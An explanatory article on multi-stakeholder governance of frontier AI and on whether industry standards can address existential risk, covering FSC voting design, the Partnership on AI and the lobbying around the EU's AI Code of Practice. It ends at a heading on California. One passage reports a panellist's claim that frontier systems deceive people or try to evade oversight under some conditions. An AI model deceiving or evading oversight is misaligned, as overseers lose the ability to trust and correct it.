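# Multi-stakeholder governance of powerful AI, and whether industry standards can cover existential risks

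## What do multi-stakeholder governance, industry standards and existential risk mean?

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, firms, civil society and affected people all have a formal role. A standard is a document that sets rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. It might specify the width of a railway track or the steps a company should follow to keep data secure. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

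People now discuss these ideas together because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A few companies build them. Some researchers think such a system could one day do irreversible damage, mostly to people who had no part in building it. Governments that want to regulate these systems often rely on standards bodies for the technical detail, so it matters who sits on those bodies and what their standards can achieve.

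### Who the stakeholders are

A stakeholder is a person or organisation that can influence a decision or is affected by it. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) compared states, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) as regulators of international business. They found that no group had all four of the qualities they looked for in a cross-border regulator: expertise, the practical capacity to run a scheme, independence from the regulated companies, and representativeness. Their cases are clothing factories, forests and mines, but the comparison applies fairly well to AI.

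Firms know the most about their AI systems because they have the test results, the training records and the engineers who can explain both. Most firms want a good reputation as well as a profit, and many executives hold sincere ethical views, but firms have to put profit first and tend to oppose rules that threaten it. A firm can enforce rules on its own staff and, through contracts, on its suppliers. It has more trouble convincing outsiders that it has done so, because they can see little of what happens inside the firm.

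Governments can pass laws, impose fines and shut an operation down, but they know less about a company's operations than the company does. They want security, growth and re-election. Foreigners have no vote, so a government has little political reason to protect them from harm that crosses its border. Organisations made up of governments, such as United Nations agencies, represent more people but have limited money and authority.

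Civil society covers charities, campaign groups, trade unions and similar bodies outside government and business. These groups are good at ethical argument and at mobilising public opinion, and they are mostly independent of the firms they criticise, but they have little business knowledge. Their main sanction is pressure, which affects companies unevenly. Abbott and Snidal observe that campaigners go after companies with famous consumer brands, such as Nike, while small makers of anonymous hardware parts escape notice.

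Affected publics are people who bear the consequences of a technology without building, selling or regulating it. Abbott and Snidal do not treat them as a separate group, but include them in an NGO category that covers every private party except the regulated companies. Separating them is useful because an organisation that speaks for people can want something different from what those people want. Worker-rights groups, for example, usually give less weight to economic growth than the median voter would. Affected people know from experience what a system does in their workplace, clinic or town. They want protection and often the benefits too, and they disagree among themselves. They can enforce very little except by voting at home, refusing to buy or suing, and it is hard to sue a company in another country. For an existential risk, the affected public is everyone alive and everyone who might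 have lived later, including people who cannot vote, boycott or sue because they do not exist yet.

### What counts as a formal role

Under multi-stakeholder governance, people from each group have a seat, a vote or a veto, so the others cannot go ahead without them. Many other arrangements involve several parties without giving them a formal role. In a consultation, a government invites comments on a draft law but does not have to change the draft in response. In self-regulation, an industry writes rules for itself, as the chemical industry did with its Responsible Care programme in 1987, after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India. A treaty is an agreement between states, and it applies to companies only indirectly, through national law.

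Abbott and Snidal place governance schemes in a triangle with states, firms and NGOs at its corners, according to how much control each party has. In the region where all three share control, they put the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, which governments, energy companies and human rights groups drafted together, and the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds. In theory, this region is the best one, because the parties pool what they know and each can stop the others from capturing the scheme, or bending it to the interests of those it should govern. But at the end of the 2000s, Abbott and Snidal found few schemes there, some of them temporary or weak. They attribute this to the difficulty of bargaining between parties who distrust one another and to a lack of steering by governments.

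### What a standard is

The usual definition of a standard comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private bodies that bring together national standards organisations. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online glossary, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". The document contains "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results", is meant for common and repeated use, and aims at "the optimum degree of order in a given context".

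According to a note in the same entry, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, so a standard normally comes after the relevant knowledge has been gained. Under the ISO and IEC directives for their committees, consensus requires the resolution of substantial objections, so a majority cannot reach it by dismissing a serious objection.

ISO (1976) defined a standard as a document that had the consensus or general approval of "all interests affected by it". The current definition has no such phrase. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes ISO and IEC standards as the work of delegations from many countries, each with an equal vote, and standard-setting in general as led by industry. Whether the people a technology affects can object to a standard depends a good deal on how far their national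 delegation includes them.

Standards development organisations (SDOs) produce standards by formal consensus procedures. They include ISO, IEC, the International Telecommunication Union (a United Nations agency) and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Some scholars use the word "standard" more loosely, for any influential rule that an expert body writes, including the guidance of a business consortium. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use the narrow ISO/IEC sense because the broad one covers too many kinds of document. The narrow sense also usefully distinguishes a standard from a frontier safety framework, which is one developer's published policy for finding and managing severe risks from its most capable models.

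*Standards for Global Markets* (Büthe, 2010) explains that complying with a standard is voluntary unless lawmakers make it the technical basis of a law or regulation, which they do more and more often. A firm may still follow a voluntary standard because a large customer insists. In either case, someone has to check whether the product or organisation meets the standard. This check is called conformity assessment, and the firm itself or an outsider can do it. A shop that stocks only kettles with a recognised safety mark is relying on conformity assessment.

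### The four problems that standards address

People write standards to solve different kinds of problems. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, sorted these by whether everyone gains from doing the same thing or each gains from leaving the effort to others, and by whether the side effects are physical and technical or come from public policy. Roberts and Ziosi describe the four resulting kinds of problems as they apply to AI.

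Technological interconnection means making things fit together. For example, a train cannot run straight through from one railway to another if their gauges differ. Transactional interconnection concerns dealings between organisations or people. A standard contract, for instance, saves a landlord and a tenant from negotiating every clause. A physical externality is a direct effect of one party's activity on another, such as factory smoke drifting over the houses next door. A standard can limit the smoke or call for a filter. A policy externality arises when one country's laws affect people in another. A toy maker that sells in two countries with different safety laws has to satisfy both, and a common standard can spare it from making two versions of the same toy.

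Roberts and Ziosi found little demand for interconnection standards in advanced AI outside open source, since AI systems from different companies mostly do not need to connect to one another. Standards bodies have worked far more on safety and ethics, and on rules that several jurisdictions can share.

That affects who will adopt the results. Firms want interconnection standards out of self-interest, because a gauge or a form of contract becomes more useful to each firm as others use it. Safety is different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms can each install a safeguard that costs the installer 3 and is worth 2 to each firm, because an accident at either one would hurt both. If both install it, each gets 4 of benefit for a cost of 3 and is 1 better off. If only one installs it, that firm ends up 1 worse off, while the other gains 2 at no cost. Each firm does better by skipping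 the safeguard whatever the other does, so neither installs it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Abbott and Snidal regard it as the kind of problem regulation normally addresses.

In that example, both firms would welcome a rule that bound them equally. Now suppose that an accident mostly hurts outsiders, so that each safeguard is worth 1 to each firm and 10 to the public. If both firms adopt the safeguard, each pays 3 for a benefit of 2, which leaves it worse off than if neither had. The public gains 20 and the firms together lose 2, but a committee of firms alone would have no financial reason to adopt the rule.

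Roberts and Ziosi say that standards on physical externalities typically need a push from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. The case is less clear for policy externalities, because a company that sells in many countries would rather follow one set of rules than many. But it seeks a common standard only because governments have passed laws, and the standard is of limited use until those governments accept it. Much of the pressure therefore still comes from outside the industry.

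### Catastrophic and existential risk

Safety standards mostly deal with harms of limited scale, such as an electric shock or a polluted river. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, since the survivors could rebuild and change their rules. An existential risk is a risk of a disaster from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the clearest case, but the term also covers a world in which people survive but have permanently lost the power to decide their own future.

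People who worry about existential risk from AI mostly have misuse or loss of control in mind. Brian Tse described both in a panel transcribed in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). He described misuse as AI making it easier for malicious people to launch cyberattacks or design dangerous pathogens. He said that nobody has a robust way to keep a digital superintelligence under human control, and he pointed to evidence that frontier systems deceive people or try to evade oversight under particular conditions. He also listed accidents, such as a wrong medical diagnosis, and broad social effects, such as upheaval in the labour market, which can be serious without threatening human survival.

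Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the same panel that some risks could appear very quickly and at extreme scale, and that the harm might not be visible until it was too late to act. He saw growing agreement that biological threats, advanced cyberattacks and AI that does research and development by itself call for a new kind of risk management. None of these is existential by definition. An engineered pathogen, for example, could cause a local outbreak, a global catastrophe or, at the extreme, extinction.

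Experts disagree about how likely extreme outcomes are, and survey results depend a good deal on the question asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting. An event that kills 50 people would meet this threshold, so these figures don't show how likely extinction is.

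For extinction itself there is an older survey. In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives the median answer as a 5% chance of something like human extinction, or 10% under one of the question wordings. A team at University College London took another approach and asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

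These findings are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a nearer risk. They are also opinions, not estimates based on past cases, and the London team values its answers as evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions. Still, a median of 5% for an outcome like extinction is high enough that rule-makers can hardly ignore it.

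### Who makes the rules, and by what means

Developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so their interests partly overlap with the public's. But each firm would bear only a tiny part of the total loss, and each may reason that a rival will take the risk if it does not. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with much larger stakes. The companies that know most about frontier AI therefore have too little reason to adopt costly safeguards alone, and the people with the most to lose have almost no way to enforce them. Should the industry make the rules itself, perhaps through the kind of industry-funded standards authority proposed in 2026, or should that fall to governments or a body in which affected people also have a formal role?

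Whether a standard is the right instrument for the worst cases is a separate question from who writes it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI-specific standards for risk management date from before frontier AI and deal with narrower systems, and it finds no stable scientific consensus on the newer risks. Standards committees normally work from consolidated experience, and there is none for human extinction. Experts may still be able to write useful standards based on smaller accidents, tests and theory, or governments may need another instrument for these cases, such as a licence or a ban.

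## How is a multi-stakeholder body put together?

The founders of a body that gives affected people a formal role have to decide who may join, how to divide the votes, who pays, who sees confidential information, what happens to a member who breaks the rules, and what the government does if the scheme fails. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is a useful example because it publishes its answers to most of these questions. It is a non-profit that sets standards for responsible forestry and licenses its trademark to companies that sell forest products.

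These choices affect a body's legitimacy, the quality that gives people good reason to accept a decision they dislike. Political scientists often distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who has a say, as when residents elect the council that sets their local taxes. Procedural legitimacy comes from how a body reaches decisions, for example whether it hears objections and publishes its reasons. Output legitimacy comes from results, so people have some reason to accept an unelected water authority's decisions if the water is clean and cheap. A committee of good engineers might get excellent results with no outside input, and a carefully balanced assembly might argue for years without protecting anyone.

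*The Governance Triangle* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) maps the input side of a scheme, meaning who controls it, on a triangle with firms, civil society and governments at the corners. FSC belongs on the edge between firms and civil society, because both have votes and governments have very little part. The Frontier Model Forum belongs near the firms' corner, because under its launch plan the founding companies would set up the charter, the funding and the executive board. The plan also included an advisory board, but the companies would only consult civil society and governments.

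### Who may join

Anyone can apply to join FSC, as an individual or on behalf of an organisation. FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the French text of its governing rules, set out a fairly demanding procedure. An applicant has to declare support for FSC and get written support from two members. A company also has to describe its business and its forest operations, and a charity has to prove its non-profit status. The board then considers whether the applicant is acting in good faith and whether it faces social, environmental or legal complaints. Members have six months to object. If at least two of them back an objection with written evidence, the whole membership decides.

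FSC bars its own staff from membership to prevent conflicts of interest. Agencies owned or controlled by a government can join only on conditions the board sets.

A similar body for AI would find it harder to sort applicants into groups. An AI safety charity that gets most of its money from the founder of an AI company could join as an independent voice and then vote with industry. So could a university laboratory that depends on free computing from a cloud provider. FSC asks non-profit applicants where their funding comes from, which helps, and in 2025 its members passed a motion on criteria for assigning newcomers to groups.

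A multi-stakeholder body cannot include everyone whom an AI disaster might kill. For the largest risks, most affected people can take part only through representatives, and the body's founders have to decide who chooses those representatives.

### How to share the votes

FSC divides its members into an economic, a social and an environmental chamber. As FSC explains to applicants, each chamber has a third of the total vote. Within each chamber, members from the global North (roughly the richer countries) have half the vote, and members from the global South have the other half. Ten timber companies from poorer countries can therefore have as much voting power as a hundred from richer ones. Within each regional half, organisations have 90% of the vote and individuals have 10%.

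FSC tries to decide by consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition, so unanimity is not required. *Voting at the GA 2025*, FSC's guide to its October 2025 General Assembly, lists three conditions for a motion to pass when members vote. Members with more than half of the voting power in every chamber must take part, and the motion must win more than half of the vote in every chamber and two thirds of the vote overall. Abstentions count as taking part, but not as votes for or against.

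Suppose everyone votes. A motion with 60% support in each chamber fails because its overall support is only 60%. A motion with unanimous support in two chambers and 45% in the third also fails, although it has about 82% overall. One regional half of a chamber holds only a sixth of the total vote, but its members can block any motion by voting together, because their chamber cannot get past 50% without them.

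Suppose an AI standards body has 60 firms, 25 civil society groups and 15 other members, such as universities and city governments. The table compares four voting rules for this invented body, assuming all 100 members vote.

| Voting rule | All 60 firms together | All 40 non-firms together | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote; more than half to pass | Can pass or block anything | Can neither pass nor block | Any 50 members |
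| One member, one vote; two thirds to pass | Can block but not pass | Can block but not pass | Any 34 members |
| Three equal chambers; more than half of the weighted vote to pass | Can neither pass nor block | Can pass or block anything | 28 members (the 15 others and 13 civil society groups) |
| Three equal chambers; FSC's passing rule | Can block but not pass | Can block but not pass | 8 of the 15 others |

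A weak rule that every firm supports and everyone else opposes passes only under the first arrangement. A costly safeguard that all 40 non-firms and 20 firms support gets 60 votes under one member, one vote, which is enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. With equal chambers, it gets about 78% of the weighted vote, but it still fails under FSC's rule because most firms oppose it. FSC's rule therefore prevents firms from writing the standard alone but lets them block one they dislike.

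The vetoes are unequal in practice because firms can usually carry on as before when nothing passes. The founders could change this by requiring developers to get the body's approval before releasing a model, so that a deadlock would delay the developer instead of leaving the public unprotected. A voluntary body could not impose this requirement on an unwilling firm without a law behind it.

Equal chambers also make it more important which chamber each applicant is placed in. In the invented body, each firm has about 0.56% of the total vote and each of the 15 others has about 2.22%. One university has as much voting power as four firms, so firms have a reason to recruit friendly organisations into the smallest chamber.

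Other bodies share power differently. ISO gives each national delegation one vote, and the European Commission had independent experts draft its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

Control of the agenda can matter as much as the final vote. Under FSC's rules of procedure for its assembly (FSC, 2025), a survey that counted every member equally set the order of the policy motions, and any motion the assembly did not reach would lapse. A large chamber could therefore push a proposal down the list even if it could not have defeated it in the weighted vote. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 motions, and members voted on 36 of them, according to FSC's report on the assembly (FSC, 2025). Some of the other six may have dropped out for reasons other than their place on the list.

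One of the 42 motions would have created a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples. Indigenous groups can already join FSC, but people who live in a forest may want something different from both a timber company and a conservation charity. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) would make an exception for this motion, letting members submit it during the assembly week, when FSC accepted no other new motions. The motion does not appear among those that FSC lists as passed. Four equal chambers would each have a quarter of the vote, so the existing three would have had to vote to reduce their own share. An AI body that left out an important group at the start could have the same difficulty adding it later.

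### Who pays, and who sees confidential information

FSC gets money from trademark licences, grants and donations, membership fees, investments and charges for its services. Its statutes forbid contributions with restrictions that could compromise its independence. Membership fees depend on whether a member is in the global North or South and, for organisations, on their type and size.

Licence fees free a body from relying on one donor, but the income grows with the use of its label, so the body may hesitate to write a standard that many of its paying customers would fail. Self-regulatory organisations have a similar problem. FINRA, for example, oversees US brokerage firms and depends on fees from them. Fixing the fee by law partly addresses this, because a firm then cannot threaten to withhold it.

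Confidentiality is easier to manage in forestry than in frontier AI. A company that applies to FSC's economic chamber can ask the board to keep its financial details private, and outsiders can still inspect the forests. With frontier AI, the evidence that rule-makers need may be a trade secret. It may also be dangerous to disclose, such as a test report that explains how to get a model to help with a pathogen.

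A body can give different people access to different documents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of plans for AI emergencies. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response and what they would do. An independent technical panel would write the emergency scenarios, and its members would rotate, partly to limit capture. Many people could read the scenarios, but access to the plans might be limited to the relevant parties and the authority running the registry.

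Mengesha does not list civil society groups among the organisations that file plans, so these groups might have to rely on an authority's summary of plans they had not read. As a compromise, a few of their representatives could read the plans under a duty of confidentiality. They could then say publicly whether the summary was accurate, although they could not show anyone the proof.

### What happens when a member breaks the rules or the body fails

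Any FSC director can propose expelling a member, as can any member with the support of two others. The grounds include breaking FSC's policy on unacceptable activities, which covers illegal logging and violations of workers' rights in forestry. The board examines the case and gives the accused member a month to respond. If the member contests the board's preliminary finding, the General Assembly decides. If the usual passing rule applies to that vote, half of the economic chamber could block a company's expulsion even if everyone else supported it.

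Members can also resign with two months' notice, so expulsion is only a serious threat if membership is worth keeping. A timber company may need FSC's label to sell to a large retailer, but an AI developer with few rivals might lose little by leaving. Mengesha suggests that organisations put up a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when one of their own declared triggers occurred. Good plans could also earn them access to public computing resources or government contracts.

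Measures like these need a government's support. Abbott and Snidal found that largely private schemes lacked steering by states and international organisations, which they call "orchestration". Directive orchestration uses public authority, for instance by making a government benefit conditional on compliance. Facilitative orchestration, which they especially emphasised, relies on help such as money, expertise or public endorsement.

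Even a body with support could collapse or be captured by industry. A government could prepare for this by passing a law in advance that takes effect if the body misses a deadline or if an independent review finds its standard too weak. Firms that disliked the law would then have a reason to make the body work. For irreversible harms, the government needs this fallback before the first failure, because it may not get a second chance.

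### Have these bodies protected people?

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reaches discouraging conclusions about 40 international multi-stakeholder initiatives (MSIs) that set standards affecting human rights, including FSC, Fairtrade International and the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights. Only one, the Global Network Initiative, was specific to technology. MSI Integrity, which grew out of research that began in 2010 at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of procedures and policies, and observed meetings. For some questions it studied a smaller group, such as the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives.

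Nearly all the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body included both industry and civil society. Only 13% included affected populations, and none gave them a majority. MSI Integrity found that civil society groups were poorly placed to represent the people affected. They often had less money and time than the companies, disagreed with one another, and had to win company support for major reforms. Decision rules that required company support could favour the status quo, as in the invented vote above.

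Enforcement was weak too. Most initiatives did not require unannounced audits. None of the ten oldest or ten newest had procedures that dealt with the full range of difficulties people face when they report abuse, such as reprisals or an auditor who does not speak their language. Eighteen initiatives had the power to discipline members, but only 11 of those published a list of suspended or expelled members. Almost a third had no complaints procedure of their own. Of the 27 that did, only three required input on the remedy from the people harmed.

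MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives had failed as a way to protect human rights, although they could be useful for learning, experimenting and building trust. It argued that governments should treat such an initiative as a sign of a gap in the law and fill that gap with binding rules.

The evidence for poor design is stronger than the evidence for poor results. Researchers can easily verify from documents that an initiative lacks a complaints procedure, but they can't infer from this how workers would have fared without the initiative. Only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on affected people in the previous five years. Outside research, mostly on farming and forestry, was mixed and inconclusive. FSC's careful division of votes therefore gives it a good claim to input legitimacy, but its output legitimacy is harder to establish. The Harvard Human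 Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs*, a response to the report, cautioned against giving up on such initiatives too quickly, but it was a commentary, not a new study.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI has tried to bring AI companies and their critics together. Large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed it in September 2016. By October 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020), and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

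One of these was Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for human rights in the digital world, which had joined about a year earlier. In *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, the group said it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding people accountable for harms to human rights. It also warned that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards.

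Access Now said in its resignation letter that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or encourage them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so deeply that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now's own work. Access Now wanted a complete ban on technologies it considered incompatible with human rights, such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold the technology, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had campaigned for bans.

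Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice took time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She told VentureBeat that corporate members had already made some incremental changes. For example, Facebook and Microsoft had joined a contest to detect deepfakes. She also cited some work on fairness, accountability and transparency, but declined to name the organisations that had taken part in it. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership judged each topic case by case and was not always in the best position to take a stance.

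Lyons may have been right about the pace, but outsiders could not check much of her evidence. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so it was hard to tell whether civil society had influenced them. Non-profits outnumbered companies, but their majority gave them little power because the Partnership could not bind its members. FSC can at least refuse its label to a company that does not meet its standard.

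The Partnership continued after Access Now left. In its launch plan, the Frontier Model Forum praised the Partnership's contribution and promised to support such multi-stakeholder efforts. In 2023 the Partnership published two voluntary guidance documents, one for organisations that make or share synthetic media and one for developers that release large general-purpose models.

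## What happened when many parties wrote rules for powerful AI?

The Partnership on AI could advise its members but had no legal backing. Two later attempts to write rules for powerful AI involved legislation. In the European Union, more than a thousand people took part in drafting a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. In California, a year and a half of amendments turned a bill offering developers protection from lawsuits into a voluntary scheme for recognising AI auditors.

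### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can do many different tasks. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law, for example. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing a "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act sets out these duties only in broad terms. The Code of Practice gives detailed, non-binding guidance on how to meet them (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*).

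The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they started in September 2024 and gathered feedback through plenary sessions and workshops. The Commission counted nearly 1,400 participants in the first round. Non-profits that applied to help included Access Now, Mozilla and the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters journalist Coulter. Participants had to volunteer, whereas organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lot.

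Participants could comment on each draft but not vote on it. The experts chose the wording, and the Commission and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, decided whether the final text was adequate. The process was therefore closer to a very large consultation than to the Forest Stewardship Council, whose members can vote down a motion.

Developers had extra leverage because a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. A civil society participant told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures. The participant expected the drafters to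 give the companies enough to get them to sign, though not everything they wanted.

### Did developers have privileged access?

In April 2025, shortly before the Code was due, Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl reported that the experts who chaired the working groups had held dedicated workshops with model developers. Their report drew on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers they had obtained. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were from the US, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and according to the report's sources, they did not receive the promised minutes.

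Civil society groups attended larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance through an online platform. Other participants could vote for a question, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. During the meeting, participants could react to speakers with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. The groups often had little time to read a draft, and many relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. According to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, the only workshop for civil society came after the third draft, when officials said only minor changes were still possible.

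Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". He told Kroet that all participants had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers.

Google was right about the numbers, but a company in a small workshop with the drafters has more chance to influence them than one of several hundred organisations in a muted video call. Regnier's answer is also hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. Some of the evidence for these workshops is anonymous, but Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement on the record as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of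 Practice* also reports private meetings with leading US companies, which it says had exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

Separate workshops can be justified, because developers know how they test their models and may not want to discuss the details in front of competitors or the public. But officials could have circulated a summary, or invited a few civil society experts under a duty of confidentiality.

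In June 2025 the two campaign groups took a different matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. They complained about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that one consultant, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and that another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from selling generative AI services. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can influence which ones the drafters notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they might be a problem from a democratic point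 of view.

Reporters Without Borders left the process in protest. Other groups stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them, even though their presence might help the Commission present the result as inclusive. When the Code came out, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen did describe it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Civil society was divided, and Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some praised the process's openness but said its speed and technical difficulty had kept others out.

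### What changed between the drafts

The Code went through four drafts. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the second draft required developers to look for and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight. It let them choose whether to deal with "additional risks", which included risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment.

Google and Microsoft then asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move from the compulsory list to the optional one. The third draft made that change, so a developer would have to consider discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Van der Geest objected that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

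The timing does not prove that the lobbying caused the change, since the experts may have had their own reasons for a narrower list. Many people who work on catastrophic risk prefer a short list of extreme dangers to a long one that covers every social harm. Still, the companies got the specific change they asked for, while civil society groups protested against it.

In March 2025, some members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act complained to Virkkunen that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). They considered it undemocratic for unelected experts to narrow a text that elected legislators had agreed. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers also worried about pressure from the Trump administration. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code that spring.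 The Commission's own priorities had also shifted from regulating AI to making European companies more competitive.

A group of safety experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted stricter rules on extreme risks. According to the news site Pulse-Z, they asked for compulsory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems before release, clear thresholds for when a model would be too dangerous to use, and a way to handle unforeseen risks.

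The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It requires evaluation by independent outsiders, with exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find anyone qualified. But the Code sets no common risk threshold. Each developer defines and must justify its own levels of acceptable risk, so two developers could follow the Code faithfully and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

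The industry apparently put most of its effort into copyright. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk reduction, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The second draft would have required companies to do "copyright due diligence" on data they got from others. The third required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about that data. A ban on uses of the model that infringed copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

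Authors and publishers also disagreed among themselves. Under the final Code, developers are to respect robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated programs may visit. Many rights-holders considered this too crude because the file was never meant for copyright, but Marcelin and Apraxine note that rights-holders could not agree on one replacement. Developers had an easier task because they mainly had to agree on which duties to oppose.

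The Commission published the final version of the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. It contains 40 measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some technology companies complained that the Code went beyond the AI Act, while others welcomed the latest changes. Civil society groups and rights-holders acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. In October 2025, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman that the Code excuses developers from supplying missing energy data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

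### Who signed, and what happens to those who did not

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, down from 28 in an earlier version. The current list omits eight of the earlier names, none of them a leading model developer, and adds one.

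Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show that it complies on transparency and copyright in some other way. According to TechInformed, it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of the Code and said that Europe was heading "down the wrong path". No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, and no major Chinese developer is on the current list.

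A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act, but it gives up a simpler way of proving that it does. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently. This means they still have a regular channel to the regulator now that the drafting is over.

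The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models for the first year, but it has had that power since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's refusal is riskier than it was in 2025, because the company can no longer avoid the question of how else to show compliance.

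The Commission could also give the Code general validity across the EU, unless a qualified majority of national experts voted against this. In a few years, harmonised standards should supplement the Code. For now, the EU has a middle course between self-regulation and detailed law, in which companies must comply but don't have to do so in the way the experts set out.

### California's first idea: a certificate that protects against lawsuits

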